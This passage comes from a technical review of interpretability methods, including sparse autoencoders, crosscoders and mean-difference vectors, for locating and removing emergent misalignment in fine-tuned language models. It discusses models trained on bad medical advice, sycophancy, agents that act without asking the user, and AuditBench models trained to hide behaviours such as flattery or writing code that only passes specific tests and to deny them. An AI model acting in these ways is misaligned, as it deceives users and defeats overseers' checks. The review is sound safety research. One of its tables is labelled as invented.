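| Fine-tuned, mean-difference direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, crosscoder latent removed | 1 | 4 | 31 |

The crosscoder had no latent specific enough to the fine-tuned model to pass the researcher's threshold. The closest candidate was active on chat-formatting tokens, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the mean-difference direction, computed by subtracting the two models' average activations on medical prompts. The mean-difference direction helped somewhat in restoring the original model's behaviour. Copying the outputs of attention heads between the models nearly restored it. This method was adapted from work on function vectors, which copies those outputs from one prompt to another.

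Removing a formatting latent was unlikely to improve medical advice, so the failure in the last row reflects the search more than the ablation. It isn't surprising that the search found a formatting latent, since Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-specific latents in their better crosscoder were mainly active on formatting tokens. The threshold may also have been unsuitable. If fine-tuning strengthened an existing representation, the relevant latent could be useful to both models and so fail a test for latents specific to one of them.

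The experiment used one random seed and one crosscoder. Crosscoders can succeed on this kind of model, since Kassem and colleagues found relevant latents in their Qwen organisms even with standard BatchTopK crosscoders. But the same crosscoders failed on all three of their misaligned Llama models, so the failure is probably not just a mistake in one experiment. When a crosscoder finds no relevant latents, that is only weak evidence that the model has no relevant features.

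### SAEs trained on activation differences

A simpler option is to subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at every token and train an ordinary SAE on the result. The dictionary then doesn't need to represent what the models have in common. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents that accounted for differences between the two models' predictions, and steering negatively with one of these removed role-play from the chat model's answers. They describe these findings as preliminary.

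Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, repeated the KL measurement with a difference SAE. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and its error only 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed about 60%. But the difference SAE explained less variance than an SAE trained on the chat model (82% versus 91%), possibly because some of the difference between the models has no effect on behaviour. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap. Dumas and colleagues also searched a base-model SAE for latents that had become more active, much as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but could not interpret what they found. They suggest their SAE may have been too small or the difference between the models too large.

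Kumar compared the difference SAE and the crosscoder on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Latents scored higher if they were active only on prompts with the trigger, and the best latent scored 0.40 in the difference SAE and about 0.01 in the crosscoder at the main layer. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the test counted each latent as active on its top 5% of examples while 20% of the examples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of them. The comparison disadvantaged the crosscoder, which used the older penalty, and both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens. The test also measured only detection, so the difference SAE's best latent may represent the year in the prompt without causing the insecure code.

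Ablating a latent from a difference SAE requires running both the original and fine-tuned models. At each token, the researcher encodes the difference between the two models' activations and subtracts the latent's contribution from the fine-tuned model's activation. Subtracting every latent's contribution, the bias and the reconstruction error would restore the original model's activation exactly. This edit eliminated misalignment in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's test. Researchers could use a difference SAE to split the edit into parts and find which ones the trait depends on.

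If fine-tuning adds the same shift to every activation, the difference SAE can reconstruct it with its bias, without using any latent. A crosscoder can do the same with the difference between its two biases. A search through the latents would then miss the shift, even though the between-model mean-difference vector would contain all of it. Before deciding that a dictionary has missed the trait, a researcher should subtract the bias as well and check whether the medical model's advice improves.

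## What else is removed, and whether the target can be understood

Ablating a target may stop the medical model's reckless advice but also make the model worse at arithmetic or less likely to agree with a user who is right. An ablation is specific to the extent that it removes the trait without changing other behaviour. Supporters of SAEs often expect latents to give more specific ablations. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), for example, builds its steering direction from a few latents on the expectation that they will be less entangled with unrelated attributes than a mean difference.

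### Side effects at equal trait reduction

Stronger interventions usually do more damage, so it can be misleading to compare the side effects of two ablations that remove different amounts of the trait. One way to equalise them is to remove only a fraction $\beta$ of the target, either a direction $v$ or a set $K$ of latents:

$$h' = h - \beta\, v(v \cdot h) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - \beta \sum_{k \in K} z_k d_k$$

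Suppose a researcher tries both on the medical model and gets these invented results:

| Target | Fraction removed | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27% | 70% |
| Ten latents | 1 | 15% | 65% |
| Mean-difference vector | 1 | 3% | 62% |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.5 | 15% | 68% |

The vector is the more specific target when both targets remove the same amount of the trait. Removing half of the vector's component reduces misalignment to 15%, the same level as removing the latents fully, but it lowers accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 5 for the latents. Removing the vector's component fully lowers accuracy by 8 points, but it also removes much more of the trait than the latents do.

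Dividing the accuracy lost by the reduction in misalignment assumes that the two grow in proportion. Here the vector lowers accuracy by 0.33 points per point of misalignment removed at full strength, but by only 0.17 at half strength. Measuring several strengths and comparing the two curves is therefore better than comparing single ratios.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, used this kind of comparison for steering. They found the strength $\alpha^*$ at which steering reached a chosen fraction of its largest effect, and defined the cost as

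$$\text{accuracy}(0) - \text{accuracy}(\alpha^*)$$

They ran into two problems that could also affect ablation. When they steered models towards shorter reasoning, the largest apparent effect came from broken, often empty outputs. They therefore excluded any strength at which more than 10% of outputs failed before choosing the level to match. Their multiple-choice test also seemed to show that steering didn't reduce accuracy, because the model processed each question only once and they steered only the question's last token. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. A test of side effects should therefore use long answers if the ablation acts throughout long answers.

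*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends measuring both general ability and specific behaviours that should stay the same. AxBench did not check for changes in unrelated concepts, so its results do not show which target is more specific.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects more broadly, comparing 23 methods on two Gemma models with tests that included knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any method acting on activations that had a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects. Methods that optimise the intervention during training tended to offer better trade-offs than those that do not, such as mean-difference vectors and SAE latents. On prompts in other languages, the intended effect often persisted but the side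 effects grew. Testing only on questions similar to those used to find the target could therefore underestimate the damage.

The formula for the edit matters too. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes how far the activation should move with respect to the target, then looks for the edit that least disturbs other meaningful directions. Ordinary projection is the shortest edit that removes the component along $v$, but the shortest edit isn't necessarily the least harmful. If a matrix $\Sigma$ describes how strongly other features use each direction, applying the same idea to ablation gives

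$$h' = h - \frac{\Sigma^{-1}v}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\,(v \cdot h)$$

This also makes $v \cdot h'$ zero, but it moves the activation less along heavily used directions. $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate because nobody has a complete list of the features a model uses.

### How topic gets into a mean difference

A mean-difference vector includes every average difference between the two sets of examples. Suppose 90% of the reckless answers are about medicine, compared with 50% of the careful ones. Let $r$ be the average difference due to recklessness and $t$ the average difference between medical answers and others. If the two effects simply add up,

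$$m = r + (0.9 - 0.5)\,t$$

Topic often changes activations more than a trait does, so let $r = (5, 0)$ and $t = (0, 20)$. Then $m = (5, 8)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. Projecting out $m$ therefore mostly removes the medical topic. It leaves 72% of the signal in an activation that contains only the trait, but only 28% in one that contains only the topic.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows this problem on ten AxBench concepts. When about 90% of the examples came from one of five topic groups, the cosine similarity between a centred version of the mean-difference vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the vector's steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the vector still contained the concept. In the example above, the same correction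 turns $(5, 8)$ into $(5, 0)$.

Both this correction and balancing the examples require knowing about the confound and having labels for it, and it is easy to overlook a difference. In one pair of prompts from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the formal version asks for a professional email about quarterly results and the informal one for a text to a friend. The prompts differ in reader and medium as well as formality. Nadaf was more careful, matching the lengths of the reckless and careful descriptions and using 12 different contrasts for style, but the resulting subspace still overlapped somewhat with style.

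Unbalanced examples can change which latents a researcher selects, but not the latents' decoder directions. In the medical example, a latent for medicine might well rank first. The researcher could recognise it from the text that activates it and leave it out. Leaving out the topic is harder with a mean-difference vector, which combines the topic and the trait.

### Separating agreement from flattery

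Mean-difference vectors can be quite specific when the examples are carefully balanced. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviours that are easy to confuse. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim despite knowing the right answer. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, so neither predicted the other.

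In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each vector and measured all three behaviours. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over layers.

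| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

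The results for agreement are less clear than they look. Without steering, the models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. If the vector for sycophantic agreement also made the model more agreeable in general, genuine agreement could hardly have risen. Sycophantic agreement could likewise hardly have fallen when the researchers steered against genuine agreement. The test could therefore have missed a general change in agreeableness, which is the side effect one would expect.

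A second test avoided this problem, so its results are more convincing, though less impressive. On a set of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%, so both rates could move. Steering still affected the intended kind of agreement more than the other, by a factor of 4.5 when it targeted sycophantic agreement and 2.9 when it targeted genuine agreement.

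Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected out a small subspace for each behaviour. In later layers, this reduced the AUROC for the removed behaviour along its own direction to roughly chance, while the other behaviours remained detectable. They did not measure how the model behaved after this ablation alone, so the behavioural evidence comes from steering. None of the three behaviours came from fine-tuning.

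### Five vectors that moved one behaviour

Perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour. Yap steered the Qwen agent with each of the five trait vectors described earlier and measured all five traits each time, in 50 scenarios. The figures below are effect sizes, meaning the change in the average divided by the typical spread between scenarios.

| Vector | Effect on its own measure | Largest effect on another measure |
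|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 (tool use) |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.62 | 0.68 (autonomy) |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 (autonomy) |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 (autonomy) |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.75 (tool use) |

Every vector affected some other measure more than its own, and all five made the model less likely to ask the user for help. Yet no two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086. Most pairs came from different layers, so their low similarity means little, but the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors came from the same layer and had a similarity of −0.065.

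Two perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on a behaviour because later layers can combine several directions. Suppose the tendency to act without asking depends on the sum of an activation's two coordinates. Adding $(1, 0)$ then has the same effect on it as adding $(0, 1)$. For the same reason, a researcher can't tell from cosine similarity alone whether ablating a trait vector will leave another behaviour unchanged.

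Part of the overlap comes from the measures themselves. Yap counted the model as autonomous if it never asked the user anything and as deferential if it did, so these two scores are exact opposites. A model that did nothing also counted as autonomous. This matters most for the risk-calibration vector. In the condition Yap reports for it, the model called no tools in 70% of scenarios, up from 38% without steering, so some of the apparent autonomy was probably inactivity.

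The vectors also differed in ways that the five scores did not capture. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. The experiment shows that cross-effects must be measured directly, but Yap did not test mean-difference vectors, so it does not show which of the two targets has fewer cross-effects.

### The cost of strengthening a refusal latent

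Changing latents has side effects too. In the best-known early example, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, refuse more harmful requests by holding one refusal latent at a high value. They then tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

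| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Extra refusals of harmless requests are unsurprising, but the lower test scores are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the test answers, and accuracy fell even in mathematics and other harmless subjects. They saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

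One explanation is that the latent affected several behaviors, of which refusal was only the most visible. However, strengthening a latent for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini could reduce the scores even more, which suggests the main problem was the size of the intervention. Steering held the latent at a high strength even on tokens where it would normally be inactive. Ablation doesn't change those tokens, so its side effects could be much smaller. The result is good evidence that steering with a latent can lower scores, but weak evidence about the effects of ablating one.

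Later work has looked for ways to predict such effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering with a latent also moves other latents whose decoder directions are close to it. Ablating a latent likewise changes the activation along any direction that overlaps with its own. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how many latents in a later layer change, relative to the size of the steered latent's effect on the output. This measure could help in choosing between latents that reduce the trait equally well, although the paper tested it by adding directions rather than removing them.

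Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison involving latent ablation in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answers in steps to make them more or less sycophantic, then kept the latents whose average activation rose with each step. Checking several steps should filter out some latents that differ between two sets of answers for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. They ablated the chosen latents by setting them to zero, and kept the reconstruction error.

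Their best ablation reduced a sycophancy score to 0.33, the same as the better of two prompting methods. Steering with persona vectors, a kind of mean-difference vector, reduced it to 0.43. This is encouraging for latents, but the other four ablated sets scored between 0.42 and 0.48, no better overall than the persona vectors. The test used only 50 scenarios and compared ablation with steering. It also did not compare the methods' side effects at equal reductions in sycophancy, so it does not show which was more specific.

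### What a latent's label adds

Even if two targets had the same side effects, a researcher might prefer the one that is easier to understand. A latent can be labeled from the text that activates it, and a label such as "sarcastic advice" helps a researcher decide what else to test. If ablating that latent makes the medical model safer, the researcher should also check whether the model can still write satire.

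A latent's label may be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. It responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, and text written to fit the label did not activate it. Bohacek and colleagues found a similar mismatch among the latents they had selected for sycophancy. One had a label about list markers in German and Russian, though others had labels that fitted reasonably well, such as one about grandiose claims of power. They produced better labels by repeating the labelling process on their own data, which suggests that the original examples were part of the problem.

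A label can also correctly describe when a latent is active without predicting what the latent does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a latent whose most activating examples were statements by a model describing itself as an AI. Steering with it at higher strengths produced a different kind of text. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents searched for latents related to given concepts. They found some that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few that steered the model reliably.

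For ablation, a latent's label is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by removing the latent and checking whether the behaviours the label predicts change more than others. A label that passes this test helps predict how the ablation will affect responses to untested prompts. The only comparable starting point for a mean-difference vector is the names of the two sets of examples.

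### Reading a mean-difference vector

Researchers can still learn something about a vector by translating it into words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which does this in two ways for the average between-model differences described earlier. The first method inserts a scaled copy of the difference into a prompt of repeated words, then records which words the model predicts next. The second adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 everyday requests.

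To check whether these outputs were informative, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out how each of the 33 model organisms had been fine-tuned, without seeing the training data. It could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, with 2 for identifying the general purpose and 4 or more for getting important details right.

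| Information available to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens outputs, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Lens outputs, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No lens outputs, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The vector contains readable information, but much of it may be about the topic of the training data. For a misaligned model, naming either the topic or the bad advice was enough for a grade of 2. Six of the organisms were misaligned in this way, and for three of them the lens outputs alone reliably revealed harmful training data or odd behaviour.

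The researchers also tested what the vector does. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the vector with the original model's. With $u$ as the vector's direction, scaled to length 1, this is

$$h' = h^{\text{ft}} - u\big(u \cdot (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}})\big)$$

They did this for organisms trained on false facts, in three small models. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests that the vector represents something that all the training documents shared and that the models had learned to apply everywhere. For a model trained on bad medical advice, that shared content could easily include medicine as well as recklessness. The content that makes the vector readable may therefore also make it a less specific target.

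Readability also depends on how narrow the fine-tuning is. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces considerably weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agents no longer averaged above 2. Broad chat training left few traces or none. The lens may therefore work well on the medical model and poorly on a model that acquired the same trait during more varied training.

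### Giving the tools to an auditing agent

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested several interpretability tools on models that are harder to investigate. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

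With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another language model write varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. SAEs helped little with any type of model. A steering vector meant to make the models more honest lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to problems they did not have. Another steering vector, based on prompts that elicit confessions, worked better and did better than ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

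SAEs helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs without extra tools. With a list of active latents, which included some for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. Another model's hidden behaviour was to write code that only passed specific tests. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of programming problems. The label was readable, but the agent didn't see why it mattered, so it asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

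The SAE tool listed the latents that were most active on 50 general prompts. It did not compare the model with its original version, which is how Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent, so a better search might have helped more. The steering vectors were also not differences between models, unlike those in the Activation Difference Lens. This and the more varied training data in some of the *AuditBench* models may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results.

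*AuditBench* also measures whether an agent can discover a trait, which is a different task from removing it. A mean-difference vector that no agent could interpret might still remove the behaviour with few side effects.

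## When the two methods point to different places

Suppose a researcher ablates a mean-difference vector in one run of the medical model and a set of latents in another, at the same layer and tokens. Each ablation either stops most of the bad advice or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Vector ablation | Latent ablation | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Both remove the same signal, or each removes something different that the behaviour needs |
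| Works | Fails | Other latents or the reconstruction error carry the rest, fine-tuning switched some latents off, or the vector removes something extra |
| Fails | Works | The behaviour depends on parts of the latents that cancel in the average, the labels gave a poor vector, or the latents have a more general function |
| Fails | Fails | The activation holds another copy of the trait, later layers rebuild it, or both targets are wrong |

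Even if ablating either the vector or the latents removes the trait, the two targets may have nothing in common. Suppose the model gives reckless advice only when it represents both a reckless character and a confident tone. Ablating the vector might remove the character, while ablating the latents might remove the tone. Either ablation would stop the bad advice.

If ablating the latents removes the trait but projecting out the mean-difference vector $v$ does not, averaging may be the reason. In the earlier example with four latents, one reckless answer had the activation $(12, 16, 0)$ and another had $(12, -16, 0)$. The second coordinates cancel in the average, so projecting out $v$ leaves them at 16 and −16. If a later layer responds to the size of that coordinate regardless of its sign, the model will keep giving reckless advice until the latents are ablated.

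If only the vector works, the researcher may have picked latents that look important but do little when removed. Let $g_k$ be how quickly the tendency to give bad advice rises with latent $k$'s strength. For small changes, zeroing the latent lowers that tendency by about $z_k g_k$, and the average over many tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_k g_k] = \mathbb{E}[z_k]\,\mathbb{E}[g_k] + \text{Cov}(z_k, g_k)$$

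Guo and colleagues point out that the covariance can have either sign. For example, a latent might be strongest in answers so reckless that slightly weakening the signal changes nothing. Its average strength would then overstate the effect of ablating it.

If neither target works for removing the trait, the trait may still involve both. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers gave models a misaligned disposition on synthetic tasks and extracted one direction from 500 pairs of activations. Steering with that direction could make a model misaligned but only partly reversed the misalignment from training. The paper suggests that training changes the model in ways that a single direction can't fully undo.

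### The cross-test

A cross-test can narrow down these explanations by checking how each ablation affects the other target. The researcher first projects out $v$ and runs the SAE's encoder on the result, to see which of the chosen latents are still active. In a simple SAE, the encoder computes latent $k$'s strength as $\text{ReLU}(m_k \cdot h + b_k)$, so after the projection it is

$$z_k' = \text{ReLU}\big(m_k \cdot h + b_k - (m_k \cdot v)(v \cdot h)\big)$$

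The change depends on the encoder direction $m_k$, which can differ from the decoder direction $d_k$. The researcher then ablates the latents instead and measures how much of the trait signal $v \cdot h$ remains.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation was $(5, 2)$, latent A had strength 3 and latent B had strength 2. Encoders that compute $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - 2)$ for A and $\text{ReLU}(h_2)$ for B would give these strengths. The cross-test then has these results:

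| Removed | Trait signal | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Vector | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Latent A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Latent B | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Projecting out $v$ switches off latent A but leaves latent B at full strength. If the bad advice then stops, latent B's activity is not enough to sustain it. Ablating latent A leaves a trait signal of 2. If the advice stays bad after this ablation, the remaining signal is the first thing to investigate.

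The SAE may be unreliable on projected activations because it wasn't trained on any. A good control is to project out random directions that remove a similar amount of the activation and check whether the trait latents change less than they did under the original projection. Measuring both targets at later layers also helps, in case the model rebuilds one of them.

The last step is to ablate the part of the vector that the latents do not span. If the columns of $D_K$ are the chosen decoder directions, this part is

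$$v_\perp = v - D_K D_K^{\dagger} v$$

The researcher scales $v_\perp$, the part of $v$ outside the chosen latents' directions, to length 1 and projects it out. With latent B as the only chosen latent, $v_\perp$ is $(0.64, -0.48)$, and projecting it out of $(5, 2)$ leaves $(2.76, 3.68)$, which lies along latent B's direction. If projecting out $v_\perp$ stops the bad advice, the behaviour needed something outside the latents' directions. If it has no effect but projecting out all of $v$ works, the latents' directions probably contain what the behaviour needs, and the encoder may have assigned them too little strength.

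If latent A is the only one chosen, $v_\perp$ is zero because A's direction is the same as $v$, yet ablating A still leaves 2 units of trait signal. The researcher should therefore also ablate the latents and then project $v$ out of what remains. A very short $v_\perp$ also needs caution because it may be mostly sampling noise, which scaling to length 1 would turn into a full-sized target.

### The closest existing experiments

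No published study appears to have ablated both an SAE's latents and a mean-difference vector in the same model organism under matched conditions. The small experiment on a medical version of Qwen came close, but it used a crosscoder instead of an SAE, and the only latent available to remove was for formatting.

The best-matched comparison is by Tiwari and colleagues, who studied a truth direction in an ordinary chat model. They also ran half of the cross-test by measuring how much ablating each latent changed the activation's component along that direction.

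| Removed | Change in component along truth direction | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 100%, by construction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents chosen by overlap and activation strength | 39.9% | 17.6% |
| 16 latents from both lists | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| 16 latents with the most overlap | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the highest gradient | 5.5% | 5.4% |

Ablating the latents from both lists flipped two thirds as many answers as the full projection but changed the component along the direction by only about 5%. This small change suggests that much of the effect came from parts of the latents' contributions perpendicular to the direction, although Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these latents localise the direction's effect. Two ablations can therefore flip similar numbers of answers while removing different parts of the model's activations.

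It would help to know whether both ablations flip the same answers. Ablating the latents from both lists flipped about 24% of answers on Spanish–English translation but none in two of the twelve categories. If projecting out the direction mostly flipped answers on other topics, the two methods would differ greatly despite their similar overall rates.

Arditi and Chen's (2025) replication of the GPT-4o work, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, would be a good place to run the full cross-test. They reduced misalignment by ablating ten latents, but did not report projecting out the mean-difference vector they had used to find them. The latents' cosine similarities with that vector were only 0.08 to 0.14. If the ten directions were perpendicular to one another, they would together account for about 11% of the vector's squared length in Llama and 9% in Qwen.

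About 90% of the vector would then lie outside the latents' directions. Some of this remainder, $v_\perp$, presumably reflects fine-tuning in general, since the vector compares the fine-tuned model with the original. Some could also contribute to the misalignment that remained after the latents were removed. Projecting out $v_\perp$ in these models would help distinguish these two possibilities.

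### Latents that fine-tuning switches off

Latent ablation can also fail when the trait arises partly because fine-tuning has made a latent inactive, since setting that latent to zero changes nothing. To test whether this contributes to the trait, a researcher has to restore the latent in the fine-tuned model or remove it from the original one.

OpenAI looked for such losses in GPT-4o, using the same SAE with which it had found the toxic persona latent. The researchers took the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most after training on bad advice and steered the misaligned models positively with each one. Several of the ten latents that reduced misalignment most were related to answering questions or giving advice, such as latents for risk assessment and supportive advice from peers.

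The strongest latent was #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent. It had also lost more activity than any other. Steering with it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. It is most active on practical explanations in web text and on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in chats.

Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in open models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. In each model, they steered positively with one latent that fine-tuning had suppressed.

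| Model | Latent | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These are large effects, but steering may add far more than the model had lost, and so override the trait instead of restoring what was missing. A closer test would run the original model on the same text and restore each latent to its original strength:

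$$h' = h + \big(z_k^{\text{orig}} - z_k\big)\, d_k$$

The loss may not be enough to cause misalignment by itself, since many of OpenAI's restoring latents do little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes these latents as protective and the toxic persona latents as active drivers of misalignment. On that account, the model gives bad advice only if a toxic persona latent becomes active, and losing the protection makes that latent more effective.

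A between-model mean-difference vector combines increases in some latents with decreases in others. Suppose fine-tuning raises a toxic latent with direction $(1, 0)$ from 0 to 4 and lowers an assistant latent with direction $(0, 1)$ from 3 to 0. The activation changes from $(0, 3)$ to $(4, 0)$, so the difference is $m = (4, -3)$ and its unit vector is $v = (0.8, -0.6)$.

| Operation on the fine-tuned activation (4, 0) | Result |
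|---|---|
| Set both latents to zero | (0, 0) |
| Project out $v$, to zero | (1.44, 1.92) |
| Project out $v$, to the original model's average | (0, 3) |

Projection to zero removes 64% of the toxic signal and restores 64% of the assistant signal. Resetting to the original average undoes both changes completely, while zeroing the latents removes the toxic signal but does not restore the assistant signal. The vector could therefore succeed where latent ablation fails, even if the SAE captured both changes perfectly. A fair comparison requires zeroing the latents that rose and restoring the ones that fell.

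### Several personas or one direction

Researchers have described emergent misalignment as several persona latents in GPT-4o and as one direction in Qwen. The difference could come from the models, the training data or the methods.

The methods alone could make one trait look like a single direction in one analysis and several latents in the other. A mean difference is always one vector, however many parts the trait has, while a search through an SAE usually returns a list. In the example where each of four latents is active in a different quarter of the reckless answers, the differences for individual answers are $(12, 16, 0)$, $(12, -16, 0)$, $(12, 0, 16)$ and $(12, 0, -16)$, and their average is $(12, 0, 0)$. Both descriptions are correct, but the shared direction accounts for only 36% of the total squared length of these differences, so the mean-difference vector omits most of what happens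 in any one answer.

This suggests a simple check. The researcher puts the difference for each pair of answers in a row of a matrix $D$ and calculates its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how much of the differences lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share of the largest one is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

A share close to 1 means the answers differ along nearly the same line. A low share is harder to interpret, because the two answers in a pair also differ in content unrelated to the trait.

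The choice of model is a weak explanation, since several persona latents also appear in Qwen. Vetter and colleagues found five latents in Qwen2.5-7B that could cause misalignment when used for steering, compared with four in Llama, seven in Gemma 2 and nine in Gemma 3. Three of the four Llama latents and one of the Qwen latents matched ones that Arditi and Chen had selected by a different method, although both groups used the same SAEs.

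Newer work on Qwen also points to more than one dimension. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) restricted the steering vectors for Qwen3.5-27B to a few main dimensions and varied how many were kept. Misalignment rose as more were kept, which suggests a small subspace where some directions matter more than others. Nadaf's subspace in an older Qwen model had four dimensions, though Nadaf chose that number in advance.

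Whether vectors from different models agree depends more on the data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies misalignment that arises even though the training answers are not harmful. For each dataset, the researchers computed a mean-difference vector that could induce coherent misaligned answers. These vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the researchers rejected a single "evilness" vector. Along with the failed transfer between advice and code, this suggests that models share a direction partly because their datasets are similar.

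Pooling different fine-tunes does not explain why GPT-4o has several latents. Wang and colleagues averaged over nine misaligned models, but report that a single one was enough to find the most relevant latents consistently. Training method may also matter, since the GPT-4o and Qwen results differ in it as well as in model, data and analysis. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how it was trained.

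The two accounts probably look incompatible mainly because they use different methods, while differences in the data explain much of the disagreement between vectors. A firmer answer would require applying both methods to the same model organism. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT-4o because they don't have its activations, but they could with the open models that Vetter and colleagues studied.

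### Tracing a direction back to attention heads

The two methods can also identify different targets because they measure different stages of the same computation. A mean-difference vector at one layer shows what has reached that layer, but the parts of the model that produced it may be in much earlier layers.

Haseeb and Tahir used such a vector to look for those parts in three models trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They compared each model with the original, layer by layer, and chose layer 23, where the activations had moved a long way towards the misalignment vector. They then copied the outputs of all 368 attention heads before that layer, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far each moved the layer-23 activation towards the vector.

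Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir tested whether each fine-tuned model's top five heads affected its behaviour by replacing those heads' outputs with the original model's while the fine-tuned model generated answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
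|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
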